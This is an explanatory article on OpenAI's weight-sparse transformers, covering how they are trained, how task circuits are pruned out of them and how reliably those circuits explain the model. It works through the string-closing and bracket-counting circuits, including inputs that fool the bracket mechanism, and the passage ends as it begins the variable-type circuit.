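# Weight-sparse transformers and whether their small circuits capture all of the computation

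## What is a weight-sparse transformer?

A weight-sparse transformer is a language model trained so that most of its weights are exactly zero. Weights are the numbers a neural network learns, and each sets how strongly one part of the network affects another, so a weight of zero amounts to a missing connection. In an ordinary, or dense, model, nearly every weight is nonzero. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained a family of weight-sparse models at OpenAI, the sparsest with about one nonzero weight in a thousand.

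The work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse engineer a trained network into algorithms that a person can follow. Training produces these algorithms by adjusting the weights until the network predicts text well. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), a plain-language account of the project, describes the usual result as a web of connections "that no human can easily decipher". Gao and colleagues hypothesized that a network with far fewer connections would learn simpler mechanisms, some small enough to draw on a page.

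### The parts of a transformer

A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation from a fixed vocabulary. Gao and colleagues' models have a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens suited to Python code. For example, an opening bracket followed by a quotation mark is a single token. At each position, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next.

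A transformer keeps a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. The vector starts as the token's embedding, which comes from a lookup table. Each layer then "reads" the vector by multiplying it by a matrix of weights, and "writes" to it by adding a result. A late layer therefore receives the sum of the embedding and everything that earlier layers added. Each entry of the vector is called a residual channel.

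A transformer alternates between two kinds of layer. An attention layer moves information from one token to another. It contains many heads that work in parallel, and each head computes three short vectors at every token: a query, a key and a value. The head takes the dot product of the current token's query with the key of every token up to that point, uses the softmax function to convert the results into fractions that sum to one, and averages the values in those proportions. It then adds a projection of this average to the current token's residual stream. The queries and keys determine which tokens the information comes from, and the values determine its content. For example, if a head's keys match the query only at commas, the head averages the values at the commas and ignores the rest of the text.

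An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer processes each token separately. It consists of neurons, each of which computes a weighted sum of the residual channels and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. The result is the neuron's activation. The neuron then adds multiples of its activation to the channels.

After the last layer, a final matrix called the unembedding turns the residual stream into one score, or logit, per vocabulary entry. Another softmax converts the logits into probabilities. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which equals −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0 when p is 1, 0.69 nats when p is one half, and 2.3 nats when p is one tenth. The pretraining loss is the average over the whole training distribution, and the task loss is the average over examples of one narrow task.

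### Superposition

Most neurons in language models are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated features, or recognisable properties of the input. This makes a network much harder to interpret than if each neuron responded to only one feature. One explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has neurons or channels by letting them overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small networks do this under certain conditions.

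The simplest case has two features, a and b, and a single number to store them in. Each feature is zero most of the time and positive otherwise. We store h = a − b. We recover a by taking h when it is positive and zero otherwise, and recover b by doing the same with −h. This is exact unless both features are present at once, which seldom happens if both are rare. The error when both are present is called interference. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that a nonlinear readout of this kind becomes almost perfect as the features get rarer, while every linear readout misses at least half the variance of each feature.

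Elhage and colleagues trained networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were always active, the network represented the two most important and dropped the other three. When the features were rarely active, it also stored additional ones in overlapping directions. From this, they conjecture that a real language model's dense network is a noisy, compressed simulation of a much larger, sparsely connected network.

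In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) compressed a layer of a language model trained on children's stories. The layer had 8,192 neurons, most of which each responded to one describable thing, and they trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate it. Each dense neuron drew most of its activity from about 150 of the original neurons. One mixed signals tied to the words "own", "they", "together" and "upon", which have nothing obvious in common. Neurons can also be mixed without compression. Shi and colleagues note that features that do not overlap at all will still look polysemantic if their directions are rotated away from the individual neurons.

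Superposition also makes the weights hard to interpret. A single weight between two polysemantic neurons connects every feature of one to every feature of the other, and part of its effect is interference. Researchers usually address this after training by fitting a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. They then look for circuits among those directions. Gao and colleagues object that such circuits may reflect the chosen dictionary as well as the model's mechanism.

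Their alternative is to discourage overlap during training by limiting the number of nonzero weights. A neuron needs fifty nonzero weights to use all of a concept spread over fifty residual channels, but only one if the concept is on a single channel, so training should favour the single channel. However, Gao and colleagues report that in the circuits for harder tasks, many concepts are still spread over several neurons or channels, though much less than in dense models.

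### Weight, activation and circuit sparsity

The word "sparse" has several meanings in this literature. Leo Gao, who led the OpenAI project, distinguishes three of them in a post titled *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*. Activation sparsity means that each feature is active only occasionally. Circuit sparsity means that most features are not connected to most other features. Weight sparsity means that most weights are zero.

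The model that Korznikov and colleagues compressed is activation-sparse but not weight-sparse. At most 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer are active for any one token, though every neuron keeps all its connections to the residual stream. A diagram of the neurons that matter for one prompt can therefore be small while the underlying weights are still dense.

Gao argues that weight sparsity produces circuit sparsity if the neurons and residual channels are themselves treated as the features. This condition matters because when a concept is spread over several channels, having few connections between channels does not guarantee few connections between concepts. Other methods also aim at circuit sparsity, such as Jacobian sparse autoencoders, which penalise dependencies between learned features. Gao prefers zeroing the weights because it is a straightforward way to ensure that the interactions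 are sparse and contain no "interference weights", connections that exist only as a by-product of overlapping features. But some concepts in the harder circuits are smeared across channels, which suggests that the models trained so far still have some interference weights.

Mixture-of-experts models, a common design for large systems, are not weight-sparse. Such a model contains many alternative MLP blocks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Most of its weights are unused on any given token, but they are still nonzero and may be used on the next one. Each expert is also as densely connected internally as an ordinary model. Gao and colleagues therefore class these models as weight-dense, and Korznikov and colleagues add that the units that do activate remain polysemantic.

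### How the training works

Gao and colleagues start from a design close to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Their typical model has 8 layers, a residual stream 2,048 channels wide and a context of 256 tokens. They train it on Python code written by larger OpenAI models, with 10 billion tokens of deliberately simple, repetitive code and 25 billion tokens of code closer to the full range of the language. Some smaller experiments used only the simple code. The researchers changed settings during the project, and they warn that numbers from different plots are hard to compare.

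Each training step starts as usual. The model predicts the next tokens, the loss yields a gradient for every weight, and AdamW, a standard optimiser that keeps running averages of past gradients, updates all the weights. The procedure then keeps the largest-magnitude entries in each weight matrix and sets the rest to zero, keeping the same fraction in every matrix. If a matrix held the entries 0.9, −0.05, 0.3 and −0.6 and the quota were two, the procedure would keep 0.9 and −0.6. The same rule applies to the token embeddings and the biases (constants that a layer adds regardless of input).

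The gradients and the optimiser's running averages stay dense, so a weight at zero still receives an update at the next step. It re-enters the network if that update makes it larger than one of the weights currently kept, so the pattern of connections can keep changing during training. The procedure also keeps at least four nonzero weights for every neuron and attention channel to stop neurons from dying out, though Gao and colleagues found that this rule worsens the loss and are not sure they would use it again.

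At the start of training, every weight may be nonzero. The permitted number of nonzero weights, written L0, then falls linearly to its target over the first half of training, or over the first 80% for the largest and sparsest models. Sparser models need larger update steps, so the learning rate includes a factor of 1/√L0. Without this factor, lowering L0 gradually brought no benefit. A bug made the embeddings and biases go from dense to sparse quite abruptly in the middle of training, but Gao and colleagues left it in because fixing it seemed to make the models very slightly worse. They also tried a smoother method from earlier work, which adds a differentiable penalty on the number of nonzero weights. In a toy language-modelling test, it gave slightly higher loss at every level of sparsity.

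The models also have mild activation sparsity. At many points inside each layer, a function called AbsTopK keeps the quarter of the activations with the largest magnitude and sets the rest to zero. This limits what each layer reads from and writes to the residual stream. The stream itself is rarely exactly zero anywhere because it is a running sum. Some activation sparsity improved the trade-off between the model's capability and the simplicity of its circuits, but too much made it worse. A few components are exempt from the sparsity rules, notably the normalisation that rescales the residual stream before each layer and a dense table of token-pair statistics that feeds into the logits.

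Gao and colleagues fix the number of nonzero weights, so they can widen a model without adding more of them, which leaves fewer connections per neuron. In the sparsest models, one weight in a thousand is nonzero. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, report that about 99% of the weights in the OpenAI model they examined are zero. At that rate, a neuron that reads from 2,048 channels has about twenty nonzero input weights on average, which is consistent with the "few dozen connections" per neuron that OpenAI mentions. The zeros still take up space and computing time. One released model, OpenAI's *Sparse Model from Gao et al. 2025*, stores 0.4 billion weights including zeros, and sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times the compute of dense models of similar capability.

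### Nodes, edges, circuits and ablation

Gao and colleagues describe the computation in these models in very small units. A node is one MLP neuron, one attention channel (a single entry of a head's query, key or value vector), or one layer's read or write of a single residual channel. An edge is a nonzero weight that connects two nodes. The smallest possible MLP circuit has three nodes (one channel read, one neuron and one channel write) and two edges connecting them.

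A circuit is a set of nodes and edges that, according to the people who extracted it, performs a given task. Its size means little unless we know which units were counted. Korznikov and colleagues also report circuits with a median of 12 units, but they count only MLP neurons and exclude attention. Other researchers have built circuits out of whole attention heads, each of which contains dozens of nodes by Gao and colleagues' definition.

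Gao and colleagues find a circuit by pruning the model. They search for a small set of nodes that still performs the task when they ablate all the others. Ablating a node means replacing its activation with a value that carries no information about the current input. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero. Mean ablation sets it to the node's average over a dataset. Resample ablation uses the node's activation on another input, often one drawn at random.

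The choice of replacement value affects the result. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) consider the mean slightly more principled than zero, since zero isn't a special value for the model. If a channel is near 3 on almost every input, setting it to zero gives later layers a value they never received in training, while setting it to the mean keeps it roughly the same. Resampling also preserves the node's natural variation, and Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2022), in *Causal scrubbing*, prefer it to both alternatives for that kind of testing. Gao and colleagues use mean ablation, with averages over the whole pretraining distribution.

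A pruned circuit performs its task with everything else in the model fixed at its average value. In the intact model, other neurons vary with the input, and they might reach the same answer by a separate route or correct the circuit on inputs where it would fail. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also point out that the same weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each. A small circuit that performs a task may therefore not contain everything the model does on that task. OpenAI acknowledges that large parts of the sparse models' computation remain uninterpreted. Much of that is presumably irrelevant to closing a quotation or counting brackets, but successful pruning does not establish how much.

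## How is a circuit for one task cut out of the model, and how small is it?

### The tasks

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks by hand. In each one, the model reads some Python code and chooses between two continuations. The prompts come in pairs, and each prompt in a pair has a different correct answer. In the simplest task, a string opens with a single or double quotation mark, and the model has to close it with the same kind. The two prompts in a pair differ only in the opening mark, so the model can't infer the answer from anything else in the text.

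A harder task tests whether the model tracks a variable's type. The code sets a variable such as `current` to either an empty set or an empty string. Several lines later the name appears again, and the model has to continue with `.add` for a set or `+=` for a string. In a third task, the model closes a list with `]` or `]]`, depending on how deeply the brackets are nested.

The quotation task uses only marks that follow an opening bracket, because the tokenizer always combines the bracket and the mark into one token. A bare quotation mark can be part of many different tokens.

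The 20 tasks in the suite overlap, so an average over them is not an average over 20 unrelated abilities. All of them test short, regular patterns in Python. At least seven require the model to decide whether a colon comes next, and two are versions of the variable-type task, one with varying names and one with a fixed name.

### The pruning algorithm

For each task, the aim is to find the smallest set of nodes that still performs it. A typical model has about 180,000 nodes, assuming its MLP layers have four neurons per channel, as in GPT-2. That is too many to try every subset, so Gao and colleagues freeze the model's weights and use training to learn which nodes to keep.

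Each node gets one learned number, τ, between −1 and 1. A step function converts it into a mask m, which is 1 if τ is positive and 0 otherwise. If the node's normal activation is x and its average over the pretraining data is x̄, the pruned model uses

m·x + (1 − m)·x̄.

Dropping a node means mean-ablating it. The same mask applies to every prompt and token position, so a node that matters at only one token of one prompt has to be in the circuit for all of them. With the default starting values, every τ is close to 0.1, so the search begins with nearly the whole model and removes nodes.

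Gradient descent can't train the masks directly, because the step function is flat everywhere except at zero. Lowering τ from 0.10 to 0.09 doesn't change the output, so the gradient is zero and the optimiser has no direction to move in. The algorithm therefore uses the real step function to compute the output, but substitutes the slope of a sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped curve, when it computes the gradient. This surrogate gradient is biased, but it indicates whether keeping a node would help.

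The masks are trained to minimise

task loss + λk,

where k is the number of kept nodes and λ is the price of keeping one. The search for a good λ starts at 0.0001. At that price, removing 100 nodes pays off if it raises the task loss by less than 0.01 nats. Each training step uses 64 pairs of prompts.

Training rarely ends at exactly the target loss, so the algorithm then bisects on k, the number of nodes in the circuit, until the loss matches. If the loss is below the target, it tries a smaller k, and if the loss is above the target, it tries a larger one. The final k sometimes differs a lot from the number of nodes at the end of training. Gao and colleagues also rescale and shift the pruned model's logits to correct its calibration, though they are not sure this is justified in general.

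The results depend heavily on λ, the learning rate and six other settings. Good values vary, so an automatic tuner called CARBS searches for them separately for each pair of model and task. It runs 32 rounds of 8 pruning jobs, or 256 attempts per pair and 5,120 for one model on the whole suite. The circuits are generally poor in the early rounds and far better in the later ones.

A reported circuit size is the smallest that an extensive search found, so a smaller circuit may exist. The algorithm often leaves in nodes that contribute almost nothing, and the researchers removed these by hand from the circuits they studied closely. Learned masks still gave much smaller circuits at every target loss than a simpler method, which ranks nodes by a gradient-based estimate of their effect on the task loss and keeps the top ones.

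The algorithm chooses which nodes to keep and never removes individual edges, so every nonzero weight between two nodes it keeps stays in the circuit. This matters because the training objective is based on the number of nodes, while the main results are given as numbers of edges.

### The target loss

Gao and colleagues prune to a task loss of 0.15 nats unless they state otherwise. At that loss, the geometric mean of the probability on the right answer is e^(−0.15) ≈ 0.86, compared with 0.5 for an even split between the two continuations.

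A circuit can meet the target by giving the right answer a probability of 0.86 on every prompt, or by giving it 0.99 on nine prompts out of ten and 0.24 on the tenth, which it would get wrong. It could even slightly favour the wrong answer on up to about a fifth of the prompts and still pass, if it gave the right answer a probability of 1 on all the others.

The circuit therefore doesn't have to match the intact model. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 has a task loss of about 0.01, and pruning it until the loss rises to 0.15 discards whatever kept the loss lower. This gap comes from the chosen threshold, not from a limit of the method. Gao and colleagues also varied the target from about 0.5 down to 0.002 nats and found that they could make circuits as accurate as they liked by allowing more edges.

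The target also doesn't depend on what the intact model would have answered. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, used similar learned masks on image classifiers but trained them to reproduce the model's own decisions, including its mistakes. Zhang did this because training on the correct labels rewards a circuit for correcting the model's errors. The model makes few errors on tasks as easy as closing a quotation, so the two targets should be nearly the same there, but they can differ more on harder tasks.

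### Circuit size in sparse and dense models

The main comparison is between a weight-sparse model and a dense model with about the same pretraining loss. Gao and colleagues pruned both on every task at a range of target losses and averaged the circuit sizes across tasks. At any given loss, the sparse model's circuits had roughly one-sixteenth as many edges. They ran a separate hyperparameter search for the dense model on each task, so the difference is not merely due to settings that suited the sparse model.

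The main measure of circuit size is the geometric mean of the number of edges across tasks. For example, two circuits with 10 and 1,000 edges have a geometric mean of 100 and an ordinary average of 505. The geometric mean keeps a few very large circuits from dominating the result, but it also hides how much the difference in size varies between tasks. If the sparse model's circuits were 4 times smaller on half the tasks and 64 times smaller on the other half, the overall ratio would still be 16.

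The average circuit is much larger than the ones in the paper's diagrams. The best-known circuit, for closing a string, has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It is one of three that the researchers chose because they looked simple and then cleaned up by hand. In the plot that compares models of different sizes, the axis for average circuit size runs from 512 to 4,096 edges. A person could still work through a graph of that size, perhaps with software, but could not understand it at a glance.

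Gao and colleagues trained models with 0.9 million to 14.8 million nonzero weights, in networks with about ten million to over a billion weights in total, including zeros. When they held the total constant and allowed fewer nonzero weights, circuits got smaller but pretraining loss got worse, indicating that the models were less capable.

With the number of nonzero weights held constant, a wider network had both a lower pretraining loss and smaller circuits. Each of its neurons has fewer connections, and there are many more possible places to put them. In principle, the wider network could do anything the narrower one does, because all of the narrower one's connections would fit inside it.

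Longer training lowered the pretraining loss but generally made the circuits larger. Gao and colleagues have not found a way to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable.

### Counting edges and counting nodes

Counting edges almost automatically makes circuits in sparse models look smaller. Suppose a circuit contains ten channel reads and ten neurons. In a dense model, all 100 possible edges between them are present. In a model where one weight in a hundred is nonzero, the same number of nodes chosen at random would have about one edge between them. The sparse circuit has far fewer edges even if its computation is spread over just as many nodes.

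Zhang found this pattern in vision transformers, which apply the same architecture to images. Zhang removed 70% or 90% of a trained dense model's weights, finetuned what was left, and then extracted a circuit for each of 100 image classes. Each circuit is a set of nodes that reproduces the model's decisions about that class. The pruned models' circuits had about 3 and 9 times fewer weights than the dense model's, but removing that many weights at random would shrink any circuit by about 3 or 10 times. The pruned models' circuits had slightly more nodes than the dense model's, which contained 15% of all nodes on average.

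Zhang's models became sparse only after they had learned to classify images. Gao and colleagues' models are sparse for much of their training, so they can learn computations that suit sparse weights. The vision result therefore does not show that Gao and colleagues' circuits are no simpler, but it does show that a lower edge count alone is not enough to establish that they are simpler. Gao and colleagues also compare models with equal pretraining loss, which may have different numbers of nodes.

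Other comparisons are just as sensitive to the choice of unit. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained dense and weight-sparse versions of one transformer to predict the next step of short formal proofs. They then compared the circuits of a dense model and one with 75% of its weights at zero. The circuits overlapped strongly in which attention heads were selected, but their overlap in groups of connections was low and sometimes close to chance. The overlap in heads also fell sharply when they broke ties between equally scored heads at random.

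### The replication on natural language

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the comparison on English text and counted nodes. Drori trained two-layer models on 2 billion tokens of simple stories. The dense model was 128 channels wide and had 1.4 million weights. Three sparse models were 1,024 to 4,096 channels wide and had 0.5 to 1.3 million nonzero weights, which was between one in 64 and one in 500 of their weights.

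The replication used three tasks:

- **Pronouns.** The model completes a sentence such as "when leo ran to the beach, he" with a pronoun that matches the name. The names are five male and five female ones common in the stories.
- **Indirect objects.** The model completes "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the pronoun refers to the first person named and not the second.
- **Question marks.** The model ends a short sentence with a question mark or a full stop. Drori kept only sentences on which the dense model already did well.

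On the pronoun and indirect-object tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model at a given task loss. On the question-mark task, only two of the three sparse models did, and the reduction was smaller. Drori concludes that the original result mostly replicates.

This partly answers the worry about edges, since the sparse circuits also had fewer nodes on two of the three tasks. But the test was small, and Drori did not match the models' numbers of nonzero weights. The comparison was also a preliminary to the post's main argument, that pruned circuits can misrepresent what the intact model does. The weak result on question marks might reflect something about recognising questions, which depends on combinations of words and their order, or it might be ordinary variation among three tasks and four models.

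### Zero ablation and mean ablation

Drori pruned with zero ablation instead of the original work's mean ablation, because mean ablation usually produced much larger circuits at the same task loss. With zero ablation, about 10 nodes were enough to bring the loss on the simple pronoun task below 0.05 nats. According to Drori, mean ablation requires about 100 nodes for the same task.

The choice of replacement value alone makes a tenfold difference in circuit size. This is close to the 16-fold difference between sparse and dense models, although one figure counts nodes and the other counts edges. Comparisons of circuit size between studies mean little unless the studies ablate in the same way.

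The effect may not always go in the same direction. In a comment on Drori's post, one researcher was surprised by the finding and said their team's experiments had generally shown the opposite. Drori's models differ from Gao and colleagues' in depth, training text and where activation sparsity is applied, and any of these differences might be responsible.

Zero is a less arbitrary value in these models than in most. The activation function already sets three quarters of the entries to zero at many points, and Gao and colleagues chose a normalisation that leaves zeros unchanged so that zero would keep a special meaning in the residual stream. A neuron set to zero may therefore affect later layers in the same way as one that is off. Even so, Drori thought in hindsight that mean ablation might have produced circuits that were larger but closer to the intact model's computation.

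### Is the dense baseline fair?

The 16-fold figure also depends on how small a circuit one can find in a dense model. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers have underestimated dense models by looking at the wrong units. It tests subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, a dense model with 8 billion weights. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is". The paper measures this preference as the difference between the two verbs' logits.

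Many earlier studies looked for circuits among the outputs of MLP layers, the values each layer adds to the residual channels. Arora and colleagues instead used the activations of individual neurons, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. They attribute this to the nonlinear function acting on each neuron separately, which makes the network's computations more likely to line up with individual neurons. The same does not apply to the outputs, which add together the contributions of many neurons.

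They also improved the method for choosing neurons. They estimated each neuron's effect on the score with a gradient method that treats the model's nonlinear operations as fixed, and kept the neurons with the largest effects. With about 200 neurons kept and the rest set to their means, the model recovered nearly all of its normal preference for the right verb. Ablating those neurons instead removed nearly all of the preference. The count treats one neuron at two token positions as two nodes, so the circuit might be even smaller if counted the way Gao and colleagues do.

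This does not mean that Gao and colleagues made the same mistake, because their nodes already include individual neurons in both dense and sparse models. But their nodes also include residual and attention channels, whereas Arora and colleagues' result concerns only MLP neurons. In a dense model, each neuron reads from nearly all the residual channels. Even if only 200 neurons are important for a task, they may need a large share of those channels, and every connection to a channel kept in the circuit adds an edge.

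The 16-fold figure therefore partly measures how well a model's concepts line up with its residual channels. Weight-sparse training is meant to improve this alignment, so the comparison is a fair test of whether someone can trace a behaviour from weight to weight. But it is a poor measure of how many neurons a dense model uses for a simple task, and that number may be small.

Arora and colleagues' results on connections support this reading. Starting from the 1,000 most important neurons, they removed the weakest links between them and measured how much of the behaviour survived. Their best method needed about 100,000 links to recover over 80% of it. Each link is an estimate of one neuron's influence on another, not a single weight, so the number can't be compared directly with Gao and colleagues' edge counts. Still, a circuit with few neurons can evidently have a great many connections.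 Arora and colleagues acknowledge that their more comprehensive circuits contain too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

Researchers may be able to reduce the number of connections in a dense model without training a sparse one. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) replace a dense weight matrix W with the product of two sparse matrices, A and B. This inserts a new set of units between the input and the output. Each unit reads from a few inputs, writes to a few outputs, and can be ablated like a neuron. The product only approximates W, so the method prioritizes accuracy on the kinds of activations the model produces.

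Yan and colleagues compared this method with several that require training, including a weight-sparse model pretrained from scratch. At matched loss, the method's circuits typically needed fewer edges to reach the same performance. Exact factorisations with dense factors did not give the same advantage, so the benefit comes from the sparse connections and not from the new units alone. The comparison with Gao and colleagues is limited because the weight-sparse model had no activation sparsity, which Gao and colleagues found helpful in moderation. It is also limited because errors accumulated when Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in a small GPT-2 model, and they had to finetune the nonzero values to compensate. The resulting circuits describe a close substitute for the dense model, while a circuit pruned from a weight-sparse model is made of that model's own weights.

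## What do the extracted circuits say the model is doing?

Gao and colleagues interpreted three circuits by hand: one for closing strings, one for counting nested brackets and one for tracking a variable's type. Each took about one researcher-day. To check that a node did what they thought, they used activation patching, replacing the node's activation with its value on another prompt.

The circuits come from two models. According to OpenAI's *Circuit Sparsity Visualizer and Models*, the documentation for the released code, the string circuit comes from an older model with 118 million weights, including zeros. The researchers trained it with a somewhat different method that used several values of L0 at once. The other two come from a model with 475 million weights. The string circuit is by far the cleanest, which may be partly due to the model as well as the task.

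### Closing a string

Suppose the prompt is `print("Circuit sparsity`, which the model should continue with `")`.

The embedding marks double quotes on one residual channel and single quotes on another. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects double quotes and another detects single quotes, and together they write to two more channels. Channel 985, the "quote detector", is positive for both kinds of opening quote. Channel 460, the "quote type classifier", is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.

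The circuit then skips to layer 10, where one attention head copies the quote type to the last token. The head computes its keys from the quote detector and its values from the type classifier. Its query at the last token is always about the same positive number, so it attends most to the opening quote, the earlier token with a large positive key. A positive result at the last token favours `")` and a negative result favours `')`.

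To illustrate with made-up numbers, let D and S be the activations of the double-quote and single-quote neurons. At the token `("`, D is 1 and S is 0, and both are 0 at all other tokens. Let the detector channel hold D + S and the type channel hold D − S, so both are 1 at the quote. Suppose the prompt has four tokens, and the product of query and key is 6 at the quote and 0 at the other three. The quote then receives e⁶/(e⁶ + 3) ≈ 0.993 of the head's attention, and the head outputs about +0.99.

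If the string opens with a single quote instead, D is 0 and S is 1. The detector is still 1, so the head attends to the same place, but the type channel is −1 and the output is about −0.99. The type channel stores two features in one number, like h = a − b in the earlier example of superposition. The two features don't interfere because a token cannot be both kinds of quote.

The mechanism also works on long strings. With 200 more tokens, the quote's share of the attention falls to about 0.67 and the output shrinks to +0.67. The answer depends on the output's sign, which stays the same as long as the values at the other tokens are close to zero.

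The MLP layer reads two channels, computes two neurons and writes to two channels. The attention layer reads those two channels, computes a query, a key and a value, and writes its result to one more channel. These steps account for all 12 nodes. Gao and colleagues are confident that this is how the model closes strings on the task.

They also checked parts of the description on the full range of pretraining text. Fixing the query at a constant value raised the loss by 0.000026 nats per token, while setting it to zero raised the loss by 0.000147. A constant query thus preserves about 82% of the query's benefit, and the rest depends on variation that the description leaves out. The channel that receives the head's output is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted strings and near zero outside strings. The researchers chose this channel as a favourable example,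 and they say that not all nodes have such a clear meaning outside the task.

A circuit of roughly the same shape can work in a weight-dense model. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) modified a model about the size of GPT-2 and built a quote-closing circuit that runs from the embedding through the first MLP layer and one attention head to the output. Automated proofs confirmed that the circuit chose the right quote on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed set. However, Somani had replaced the head's learned attention pattern with a short program and retrained the head's output, so the proofs apply to the rebuilt circuit and do not establish how the original model closed strings.

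Somani had less success with a related task, in which the model chooses between a square and a curly closing bracket. The only circuit that was exactly right kept all 144 of the model's attention heads. Both tasks need the same algorithm with different symbols, so finding a compact circuit for one does not mean the other has one.

### Counting nested brackets

In the bracket task, the model has to close a flat list with `]` and a nested list with `]]`. Gao and colleagues are "reasonably confident" that it does this in three steps.

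**Detecting brackets.** The embedding of the token `[` writes to three residual channels. A head in layer 2 sums these into a single value channel, which is active at every opening bracket.

**Averaging.** This head's query is almost zero and its keys are constant, so it attends equally to every token so far. It writes the average of the bracket detector over those tokens to channel 1249, which Gao and colleagues interpret as the nesting depth.

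**Thresholding.** A head in layer 4 converts the depth into a yes-or-no answer. It uses the depth as its query and has a strong attention sink, an extra learned softmax entry that takes up attention but adds nothing to the output. When the depth is low, nearly all the attention goes to the sink, so the head outputs almost nothing. When it is high, the attention goes to real tokens and the head writes a signal that favours `]]`.

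The threshold can be sharp. Suppose the bracket detector is 1 at each `[` and 0 elsewhere, and the code so far has 20 tokens. A flat list has one opening bracket, so the average is 1/20 = 0.05, while a nested list has two, so the average is 0.10. Suppose also that the second head multiplies this average by 100 to get its score for one matching token, and that the sink's score is 7.5. In the flat list, the token's score is 5 and it gets e⁵/(e⁵ + e^7.5) ≈ 8% of the attention. In the nested list, its score is 10 and it gets 92%. In this example, the model switches from `]` to `]]` when the average passes 0.075.

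The model needs to know the number of opening brackets, but the average also depends on the number of tokens. This leads to two kinds of mistake:

| Code so far | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 20 | 0.05 | `]` (right) |
| Nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | `]]` (right) |
| Flat list after a comment containing `[` | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | `]]` (wrong) |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | `]` (wrong) |

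The string circuit is less fragile than the bracket circuit because its answer depends on whether a number is positive or negative, while the bracket circuit's answer depends on how large the number is. Gao and colleagues note that the depth signal takes three values, for text outside a list, inside a flat list and inside a nested one. An explanation of the channel carrying this signal therefore has to cover how strongly it activates as well as when.

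### Fooling the intact model

Gao and colleagues tested whether the model makes these mistakes. For the distractor attack, they placed the comment `# Don't get distracted: [` above a flat list of numbers, and the model closed the list with `]]`.

In the dilution attack, the unpruned model received nested lists with up to about 70 elements. As the lists grew, the activation of channel 1249 fell from over 0.25 to about 0.1, and the probability of the right answer fell from around 0.8 to around 0.2. The model wrongly closed the longer lists with `]`.

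The dilution can be smaller than in the table. According to a listener's notes on a talk about the work of Gao and colleagues, an attention sink lets the model approximate a count even though attention can only compute averages. Suppose the sink takes as much attention as 100 ordinary tokens. Two brackets then produce a signal of 2/120 ≈ 0.017 in a 20-token context and 2/140 ≈ 0.014 in a 40-token one, so doubling the length lowers the signal by 14% instead of half. The approximation breaks down only when the context is so long that its ordinary tokens together take an amount of attention comparable to the sink's.

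These attacks are stronger evidence than the pruning result alone because the dilution attack worked on the intact model. The researchers also used the circuit to predict an odd failure before finding it, which is more convincing than explaining a known failure. Since the errors also follow the activation of channel 1249, there is good reason to believe that the intact model uses the averaging mechanism and that this mechanism can determine the answer.

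The attacks do not rule out another mechanism that counts brackets correctly but has less influence on the output, because the model would still fail both tests. There is evidence that dense models work like this. *Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025) studied how models with 124 million to 7 billion weights balance parentheses in code. It found that many attention heads and neurons make their own predictions independently. Some are reliable across a wide range of inputs, while others promote wrong tokens, and the model makes a mistake when the unreliable components outweigh the reliable ones. An intervention based on this finding raised some models' accuracy from 0% to around 100%, so those models already contained sound mechanisms when they were failing.

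Redundant mechanisms also appear in models with sparser activity. Korznikov and colleagues extracted circuits for 16 prompts from their activation-sparse model, whose weights are dense. With 20 neurons each, 14 circuits gave the target word at least 95% of its normal probability. Ablating the circuit from the full model reduced the word's probability at least fivefold for only 11 prompts. For some prompts, the word kept much of its probability, which Korznikov and colleagues attribute to other pathways that support the same word.

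Somani replaced attention heads with programs in a model with about 8,000 weights, then trained the model to recover its performance. The model did the task well again, but despite its small size it had learned to bypass the programs. Inspecting the programs would have revealed a sensible way to do the task, but one the model no longer depended on. Somani had to penalize the bypassing during training to make the model rely on the programs.

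Code in which a list opens and closes earlier could also help test whether the bracket circuit is the whole mechanism. The circuit, as Gao and colleagues describe it, detects opening brackets but has no part that subtracts closing ones. If nothing else contributes, the earlier list should raise the average and mislead the model, much as the comment does. If the model handles such code correctly, some computation outside the described circuit must contribute.

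Gao and colleagues also found that the dilution attack works on dense models of similar capability, so the weakness is not specific to weight-sparse training. The dense models may also rely on averaging, but the evidence for this mechanism is weaker than in the sparse model, where the researchers could compare the errors with a particular channel. A dense model might fail on long lists for another reason, such as having few of them in its training data.

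### Tracking a variable's type

The third circuit is for the version of the variable-type task in which the variable is always called `current`. The model should write `.add` if the code began with `current = set()`, and `+=` if it began with `current = ""`.

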